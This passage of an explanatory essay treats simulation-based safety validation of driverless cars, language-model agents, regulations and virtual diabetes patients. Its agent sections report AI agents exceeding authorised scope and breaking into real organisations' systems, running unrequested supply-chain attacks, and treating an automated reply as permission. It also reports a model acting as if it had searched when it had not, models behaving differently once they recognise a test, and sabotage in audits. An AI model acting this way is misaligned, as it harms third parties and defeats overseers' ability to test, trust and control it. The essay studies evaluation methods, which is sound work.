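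The estimated rate of new types, 1,200 per million encounters, does not measure how dangerous they are. If new types lead to a crash once in 1,000 encounters, they add 1.2 crashes per million encounters, but if they always lead to a crash, they add 1,200. To keep this addition below one crash per million encounters, a developer must show that the system crashes in fewer than one in 1,200 encounters with types it has never met. The estimate is most useful for showing that a log is too short to support a claim, or for deciding whether further exploration is still finding new situations.

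### When the analysis itself may be wrong

All of these calculations could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a report which calculates a very small risk really gives the risk on the condition that its argument is sound. If $X$ is the accident and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the total risk is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

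Suppose the calculated risk is 1 in 100 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million, so the total is about 1.01 in a million, about a hundred times the calculated figure. In the example Ord and colleagues use, the calculated risk is one in a billion, and the total is still just over one in a million. Making the calculated risk ten times smaller has almost no effect on the total, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

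The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff make dose errors in roughly 1–2% of administrations, even though lives depend on correct doses. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the underlying physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

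In another case, physicists calculated before a particle accelerator opened that the risk of it producing a destructive form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The accelerator had been running for five years when other researchers found a gap in the reasoning. Their corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody had known that in advance.

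Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of each of the five premises, and the premises are independent. The chance that at least one is false is then 4.9%. If the following car would crash once in 1,000 events when a premise is false, its overall crash probability is about 50 per million events, compared with the certified one per million.

Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty is more likely to raise a tiny calculated risk than to lower it, because almost any other value is higher. They accept that the possibility of a flaw in an argument never disappears entirely, but a second, independent argument for the same conclusion can reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Two simulators that use the same list of hazards don't provide this protection, since a hazard missing from the list is missing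 from both.

### Starting from partial confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference combines such doubts with operating experience. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and others developed it to assess critical software. Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over possible failure rates and update it as data arrive. When failures are rare, the data change the distribution slowly, so unjustified details in the starting distribution can determine the result. In the conservative version, the assessor specifies only a few defensible beliefs, then finds the least favourable result across all starting distributions consistent with them.

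Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to driverless cars. The assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the death rate per mile is no higher than an ambitious target $\epsilon$. After $n$ miles without a death, the least favourable possibility is that the rate equals $\epsilon$ with probability $\theta$ and otherwise lies just above the limit $p$ that the assessor wants to certify. For small rates, reaching confidence $c$ then requires

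$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}.$$

Let $p$ be the human death rate used by Kalra and Paddock, and let the target be a hundred times lower. The miles needed for 95% confidence are:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the target | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Kalra and Paddock's method, which uses no prior confidence, required 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come partly from simulation and partly from checks on a simple safety system that supervises the learned one. Simulation can therefore make a legitimate but modest contribution to the assessor's confidence before the car goes on the road, limited by doubt about the states it may be missing.

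Even with strong prior confidence, one death in the fleet raises the number of miles required by the formula of Zhao and colleagues from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The method must allow for the possibility that the car, if it is as good as the assessor believes, is nearly perfect. A death would be very unlikely with such a car, so it is strong evidence that the car is worse than the assessor believes.

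The method also applies when the fleet moves to a new city. Suppose the fleet has driven 69 million miles without a death in the first city, and the assessor is 99% confident that the second is no more dangerous. The fleet then needs to drive another 19 million miles without a death in the second city. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, so a slight suspicion of unfamiliar hazards can require more testing than the first city did.

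An obvious objection is that $\theta$ is a guess, as are the figures in the argument from flawed analyses. The table shows that the number of miles required depends heavily on $\theta$, since an assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs none. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing $\theta$ on what fraction of systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults, but learned driving systems have only a short history. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea how likely a disaster is if an argument for safety turns out to be flawed.

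*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk management can't avoid rough, contested probabilities, because a decision has to be made and doing nothing is one of the options. That is a good reason to use such figures, but it doesn't make them accurate. They are better for undermining a claim than for supporting one. An assessor can reject a certificate of 1 in 100 million if a flaw has a probability anywhere near 1 in 1,000, but to certify a risk of 1 in a million, the assessor would have to know quite precisely both that probability and the risk the flaw would bring.

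### Releasing the system in stages

Some of the missing evidence can come only from real use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty about a self-driving car's safety, but that the same uncertainty makes it impossible to justify deployment with high confidence. It proposes combining validation and careful engineering before release with feedback afterwards and a strong safety culture.

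Developers can limit the risk by starting small. Bishop and colleagues, whose work *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) summarises, call the gradual build-up of trust "confidence bootstrapping" and use conservative Bayesian inference to control the risk at each stage. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car is free of a fatal fault, but has no idea how often the fault would strike if it existed. The chance of a fatal failure in the first stage could then be as high as 10%. If the car completes that stage without one, what is the chance of a failure in a second stage of equal length? Let $u$ be the chance that a faulty car survives one stage. The answer is

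$$\frac{0.1\,u\,(1-u)}{0.9 + 0.1\,u},$$

which is never more than 2.6%. A very dangerous fault would probably have shown itself already, and a very rare one will probably not strike in the second stage either. If the second stage is only a tenth as long as the first, the limit is 0.4%.

Developers can learn from each stage without waiting for crashes. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung proposes monitoring near misses after release and extrapolating from them. In a fictional development case, this greatly reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe function, compared with counting crashes. The method can't warn developers of a fault that produces no near misses.

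The calculation for staged release also assumes that later stages resemble earlier ones, but a growing fleet changes the conditions it operates in. A small Waymo fleet could have driven for years without overloading its remote staff. Some hazards depend more on time than on distance. A fleet can cover 300 million miles in a city without experiencing a major earthquake, and doubling the fleet doesn't make one happen sooner. After the blackout, Koopman argued in the Cyprus Mail that regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis will handle an earthquake properly. That proof can't come from accumulated mileage, so it would have to come from simulation, drills and engineering analysis, all of which have gaps.

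The public bears part of the burden of testing driverless cars. San Francisco's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times during the blackout, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. The head of the city's emergency department told the hearing that responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Local News Matters describes the episode as research and development of incalculable value that residents and visitors provided to Waymo. Unlike the cars' passengers, the patient waiting for the delayed ambulance had not chosen to take part.

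## Language models and agents tested in simulated settings

The fifth premise, that a system behaves in simulation as it does in real use, is harder to defend for a language model than for a braking controller, because the model's input is text, and the text in a test rarely matches the text in real use.

Many language models now work as agents. An agent carries out a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line, reading the results and deciding what to do next. It can delete files, send messages or break into other computers, so developers want to know how it behaves before they connect it to real systems.

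### What the simulator contains

To test an agent, a developer has to simulate everything it deals with, including users, tools, files and networks. A second language model often simulates much of this, writing the user's messages and inventing emails when the agent asks for the contents of an inbox. For security tests, engineers build networks of virtual machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built one for a fictional commercial research company. Two OpenAI models took control of the company's research systems in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

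Unlike a real network, that simulator had no security staff defending it, no cloud services and no real users. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

A carmaker can log how often drivers brake on ice, but general-purpose models have no agreed operational profile. One model may answer homework questions, write software for banks and handle customer complaints, and users find new tasks when a more capable version comes out. Attackers also look for inputs that make the model fail and then reuse them, so the frequency of a dangerous input depends partly on how the model responds to it.

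Language models and agents have no physical limit from which to measure a margin, and there is no agreed unit for how close an agent came to deleting a customer's files. Testers use scores instead. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) has a judge rate answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. Two answers that score 0.5 may still differ greatly in how close they are to causing real damage.

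### Automated audits

In October 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Petri, an open-source tool that runs such simulations automatically. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri* describes how it works. A researcher writes a short instruction for each scenario. A language model called the auditor then talks to the model under test and simulates the users and tools, and another model, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or flattery. A pilot study covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

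Fixed tests go out of date because they can leak into the training data of later models or become too easy for them, so Anthropic wants tools that generate new tests quickly. Its second tool, Bloom, takes one behaviour, generates many scenarios in which it might appear, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.

Suppose a model deceives the user in 11 of 111 scenarios. That 10% is not the probability of failure in real use, because researchers choose the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. If comparable situations make up one in 10,000 real conversations, the model would deceive users in about one conversation in 100,000, but if they make up one in 100, the rate would be about one in 1,000. Importance sampling can't correct for this because it requires the probability of each scenario in real use, which nobody knows. The judge that labels the transcripts also makes mistakes. If it wrongly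 flags 1% of harmless transcripts, and the behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, there will be about 100 false alarms for each real case.

Audit rates are more useful for comparing models on the same scenarios, but the ranking can depend on which scenarios the testers choose. Two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both published in September 2026, illustrate this. OpenAI tested whether a model stays within its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It designed this test after its agents escaped an internal security test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI looked for unrequested supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that others use. The results come from OpenAI and from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

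| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model went beyond its authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: model completed a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks much safer than the older model in one test and much more dangerous in the other. Both results may be accurate, but without an operational profile nobody can say how much weight each deserves. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so its figures describe the models without them. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caveat that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

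### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues studied it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied a similar check at OpenAI, asking GPT-5.2 whether complete transcripts came from tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It recognised the tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

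This measures what a model can detect when asked, but models also raise the possibility of a test unprompted. In tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers could partly distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of each of six open-weight models. The models therefore represent the difference internally, although this alone doesn't show that it affects their behaviour.

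Newer models seem to mention tests more often. According to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. Transformer, an AI news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned tests far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra early, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

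OpenAI says that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. On hazardous tasks in *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes simulated robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But suspicion may not have caused the difference, because a task with an obvious danger may both look more like a test and be easier to refuse. Suspicion can also lead to an unsafe action. In one episode, the model considered refusing an instruction to pour something, then poured because it thought the test "probably wants the pour done".

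If awareness does make a model more careful, a low failure rate in tests does not carry over to real use. Let $r$ be the share of test runs that the model recognises, $f_1$ its failure rate in those runs, and $f_2$ its failure rate in the rest. The measured rate is

$$m = r f_1 + (1-r) f_2.$$

If the model recognises 99% of test runs as tests ($r$ = 99%), never fails in those ($f_1$ = 0) and fails in 1% of the rest ($f_2$ = 1%), the measured failure rate is one in 10,000. In real use, where the model seldom suspects a test, it would fail about 100 times as often. More runs don't remove this bias. If 3 million runs produced no failure, only 30,000 of them would have been unrecognised, so the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on $f_2$ of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognised every run, the test would give no upper bound on $f_2$.

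Making a simulator more realistic only partly prevents a model from recognizing that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes awareness caused by an artificial environment from awareness caused by the task itself. If nobody currently gives models a particular high-stakes task, a model that receives it has good reason to suspect a test, however realistic the files and tools are.

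### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues make their tests resemble real use by building them from conversations that users had with an earlier model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the new model's share after release, and OpenAI can compare the two once the model is in use.

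Replaying conversations provides an operational profile, although of the previous model's users. It also makes the test harder for the model to recognise. Williams and colleagues used three measures of awareness, and on each one the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. When the frequency of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. In the categories where they could also make forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts, the forecasts from replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those from the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts from replays were no better on average than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as before, partly because many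 rates had barely changed.

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's term for the model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The rates still differed from those in real use, so the error came from the replay environment rather than from a change in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

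Rare failures are again the hardest to measure. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the same as the 3/n bound for 100,000 conversations without a failure. A behaviour just below that threshold could still occur about 30,000 times in a billion conversations. The sample also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Old conversations may not trigger failures that come with new abilities.

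For agents, the replay must also include the tools. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so another language model simulates the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This result is weak evidence about whether a more capable model could tell them apart.

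Outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Forecasts with an average error of 2.44 are accurate enough to distinguish common failures from uncommon ones.

### Estimating rare outputs

Because popular models answer billions of queries a day, researchers have tried to estimate failure probabilities too small to measure by replay. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made an early attempt with tiny models of one, two and four layers. They generated random text of eight kinds, such as fragments of Python code, and estimated the probability that a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's most likely next token.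 They first ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs, in which such a token would usually not appear.

Importance sampling was the most accurate, but it has to find inputs that produce the rare output. Another method avoids this search by dividing the model's internal state just before the output into two parts and treating them as independent. With 65,536 samples of each part, it can form 4.3 billion combinations and count how many would produce the token. This method was less accurate in the tests, but it might still help when a model behaves well until it sees a clue that it is in real use and no search can find that clue. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a form of splitting to the same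 problem. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens are unrealistic, since a developer could filter them out, and that dangerous behaviours probably involve long outputs or actions in the world.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses larger models and extrapolates with extreme value theory. It starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the harmful output on one attempt. This probability is perhaps the nearest thing in these tests to a safety margin, since it shows how close a query with a harmless answer came to getting a harmful one.

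Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that for large $n$ it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}.$$

They fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test, then use the formula for larger $n$. Here is an invented case with $k$ = 0.125:

| One query in | Chance of a harmful output per attempt | Source |
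|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 | Forecast |

Testing each of 1,000 queries once would most likely find nothing, but a million users would probably include someone whose query works about once in 18 attempts. The forecast is sensitive to the data. If the second measurement were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1 in 49 to 1 in 177.

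Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models. Another model wrote the queries, which asked how to make dangerous substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

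In most of these tests, the "harmful output" was one fixed sentence, because calculating a model's probability of producing a given sentence takes only one computation. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word, and its typical error was a factor of about 1.5. The method's range is about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions, but suggested that real usage data or a small trial release could supply representative queries.

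Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with a direct estimate for whole answers. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight the results as in importance sampling. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They also show that testing one attempt per query can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

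Rewording a request had a surprisingly large effect on the estimated probability of a harmful answer. In one case, an ordinary paraphrase raised it from about one in a million to 19% for Phi-4, another small model. A safe result for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings. Angell and colleagues also checked their method against only 10,000 plain samples per request, which makes estimates as low as one in a million hard to verify.

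Estimates for 30% of the paraphrased requests were enough to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. But both groups came from a random split of a single set, so this test again leaves out any change in what users ask. The experiments covered single answers from small models, and the method needs access to the model's weights. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the forecasting approach to agents and trains them so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of the worst case in a larger set.

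### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its security tests. Help Net Security reports that a misconfiguration had left a third-party test environment connected to the internet. Irregular, a company involved in the testing, said there had been related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment, according to Johnson at the news site CyberScoop.

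AISI reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Abdullahi reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that AISI could not determine whether the agents knew they were dealing with the real world or thought they were still in a fictional test.

Whether an agent believes it is in a simulation affects how developers should interpret its test results. An agent that attacks only because it thinks its target is simulated might behave worse in tests than in real use. But if it can mistake a real network for a simulated one, the same belief could lead it to attack a real organisation. The agent's belief that it was being tested is therefore a weak reason to discount a simulated attack, unless the developer can show that the agent reliably recognises real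 systems.

### Margins measured in computing power

Some AI developers have tried to set a safety margin by rule. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and required new tests whenever the effective computing power used in training quadrupled. It also required a safety buffer larger than that interval, so that a model just below the warning level at one test would not become dangerous before the next. Like the factor of 1.5 for aircraft, this buffer doesn't depend on an operational profile.

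The buffer depends on capability growing fairly steadily with computing power and on the tests revealing everything a model can do. AISI noted in its network test that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results without more training. Because the buffer concerns what a model can do, it also offers no protection against a model that behaves better in tests than in use.

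In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around regular risk reports and safety roadmaps. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. By contrast, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped requiring prescribed calculations in 1988, it kept its limit on fuel cladding temperature.

### Withholding a system after a simulated failure

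OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. Failing a simulated test can justify withholding a model, even if passing one isn't enough to justify releasing it, provided that safe models rarely fail the same test.

Suppose that 20% of comparable models are dangerous. Dangerous models usually recognise a simulated safety test, so only 10% of them fail it, and 1% of safe models fail too. Passing is then very weak evidence of safety, because it lowers the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 18.5%. Failing is strong evidence of danger, because it raises that probability to 71%.

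This changes if the test also makes safe models fail. If 10% of them do, the probability after a failure is 20%. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that in audits of Google's Gemini agents, more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced the measured sabotage rate to near zero. The test itself may therefore have caused much of the earlier sabotage.

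AISI's simulation raises similar doubts. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have said no. However, Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt this outside a simulation, and says the main limitation of its results is the model's awareness of the simulation.

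A developer can withhold a model while it investigates such doubts, for example by repeating the scenario with clearer instructions and a more realistic supervisor. Delay has drawbacks, but it is easier to reverse than an attack on a real organisation. If the failure disappears under realistic conditions, it is no longer a good reason to withhold the model, but the developer still lacks evidence that the model is safe enough to release. If the developer instead retrains the model until it passes the same scenarios, passing is weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have learned only to handle those scenarios or to recognise them.

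## What regulators accept in place of real tests

Several regulators let developers replace particular real tests with simulation, but none of the authorities discussed here approves a new system on simulation alone. The nearest case is the American nuclear arsenal, which weapons laboratories have assessed without nuclear explosions since 1992, though they still rely on data from more than a thousand earlier ones.

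### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which take over the whole task of driving. The forum adopted the same requirements twice because countries belong to two separate agreements. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* names the United States, Canada and China among the 13 countries that voted for Regulation 26. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so even if the US adopts the rules, no federal authority will issue an approval.

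Regulation 185 takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 members, or at least 13, object. The United Nations (2026) sent them a notice on 30 July, and they have six months from then to respond. Published estimates of the date vary. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives roughly one month after the vote, while CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European association of car-parts suppliers, gives late 2026 or early 2027.

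A manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. According to the UN session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after approval than on strict pass-fail tests. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Simulation tools also need a credibility assessment, a documented check that they are accurate enough for their stated use.

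Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's paragraphs on evidence. Foretellix sells test-planning software and welcomes the rules. Assessors check whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" supports the safety case, so simulation can fill a gap in the track tests. The manufacturer chooses and must justify both the coverage metric and the target.

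Coverage does not measure the probability of failure, and combined coverage can reach 100% even when most conditions were tested only in simulation. Suppose a manufacturer divides its operating conditions into 1,000 classes and tests 950 of them only in simulation and the other 50 both in simulation and on a track or road. Its combined coverage is 100%, but the real tests provide no direct evidence about the 950 classes, so the claim that the simulator is accurate for those classes rests on the credibility assessment.

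The human benchmark is also vague. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, said in its comments on the draft global regulation that the benchmark "lacks objective measurement criteria". Without a numerical benchmark, nobody can calculate how many failure-free trials would be enough.

Authorities can check a manufacturer's claims with confirmatory tests of their own. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 European Commission proposal to explain this part of the draft. Under the proposal, these tests may also be virtual if they stay within the scope of the simulation tools. An authority that ran all its confirmatory tests on the manufacturer's simulator would repeat any error in it, but the manufacturer would still have to supply track and road results.

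GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date for official guidance on such questions, which is after Regulation 185 is due to take effect. In the meantime, assessors can use ISO/PAS 34506, a new international standard described in Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. The standard covers a simulator's performance, development and use in testing, but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

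### Europe's rules for the simulator

The European Union has its own regulation for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Approval can draw on simulation, track tests and road tests, but "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must conduct or witness the listed tests that apply to the vehicle's operating conditions. In one, the vehicle follows another that brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² or more, much like the car-following example. In others, a pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h or a cyclist at 15 km/h.

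These tests can't establish that serious failures are rare. The regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or almost three and a half years for a thousand vehicles running continuously. Three hundred track tests without a failure would only show, with the same confidence, that the probability of failure per test is below about 1%.

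Real tests are much better at exposing a simulator that is consistently wrong. In the earlier example, the simulator overstated the car's braking, and none of the 3 million runs showed it. A single test on the track would expose the error, because the car would stop 16.7 metres past the predicted point. But a test on a dry track in summer doesn't reveal an error in how the simulator models ice, so the regulation requires tests in different environmental conditions. For conditions that remain untested, the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle is safe.

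The regulation also sets out how to assess the simulator's credibility. The manufacturer checks the code, estimates numerical errors and identifies the inputs that most affect the result. It then compares simulated quantities, such as speeds and distances, with real measurements. Finally, it works out how uncertainty in the inputs and the model affects the result, and adds safety margins based on that uncertainty.

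The last step matters when the following car in the simulation can brake at only 4 m/s² and stops 3.3 metres behind the car ahead. Whether that margin is acceptable depends on how accurately the manufacturer knows the car's braking. If it knows the braking to within 0.1 m/s², the real gap could be about 1.3 metres smaller, and the car would still stop in time. If it knows the braking only to within 0.3 m/s², the real value could be 3.7 m/s², and the cars would collide.

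The regulation does not specify how accurate the simulator must be or how large the safety margins should be. The manufacturer proposes and justifies the accuracy threshold. The authority may carry out physical tests of the simulation tools, but it may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's expertise with its own.

The regulation's validation requirements are also in some tension. The assessment has to define the range of uses for which the simulator is valid, but the manufacturer must also choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs "in the same manner" outside them. The engineers who applied the Crater formula to the foam that hit Columbia assumed that it would still work outside the cases used to validate it, and they were wrong. A manufacturer can defend that assumption for a change of speed if the physics is well understood, but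 it is harder to defend for a kind of road user that appears in none of the validation scenarios.

After approval, the manufacturer must report serious events without delay and show in a yearly report that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before release. The yearly report gives the authority a later check on the simulator. These details come from the 2022 text. The European Commission amended the annex on assessment in 2026 and added requirements for automated valet parking.

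### Automatic braking and the wider talks

Regulators have gone further with automatic emergency braking, a simpler system that stops a car when the driver fails to react. UN Regulation 152 covers these systems, and according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2024), an adopted amendment permits virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones. Foretellix's *Virtual Testing Gains Regulatory Ground* says that under the proposal behind the amendment, at least 30% of the required tests would stay physical, with at least one for each variant of a scenario, and the manufacturer would have to validate the simulator under an annex to the regulation.

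UN experts are now discussing virtual tests for vehicle regulations in general. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports on a workshop in May, where most participants wanted to start from the automated-driving rules rather than from Regulation 152, and to keep virtual testing as an alternative to physical testing. They still had to agree on credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these were still unsettled in November, as were the qualifications that authorities and test organisations would need. Participants proposed another workshop in January.

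### Virtual patients

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin and have to take it as a drug. An overdose can kill within hours. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. Developers used to test these algorithms on animals before trying them on people.

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova in place of those animal trials. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator, which has 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Each patient is a set of values for equations that track glucose and insulin through the body. The researchers based these equations on detailed measurements of 204 people without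 diabetes, then adjusted the equations for the disease. The simulator also includes the errors of the glucose sensor and the limits of the pump.

Simulation is in one respect a harder test than an animal trial, because 300 simulated people vary in ways that a few dogs do not. But Kovatchev and colleagues stress that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients. They use the simulator to reject poor algorithms before a clinical trial, not to replace the trial.

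The first algorithm designed entirely in the simulator was tested on 20 adults in hospitals in the US, Italy and France. *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues, 2010) reports that episodes of low glucose at night fell from 23 to 5. The algorithm took less than six months to develop, whereas animal trials would have taken years.

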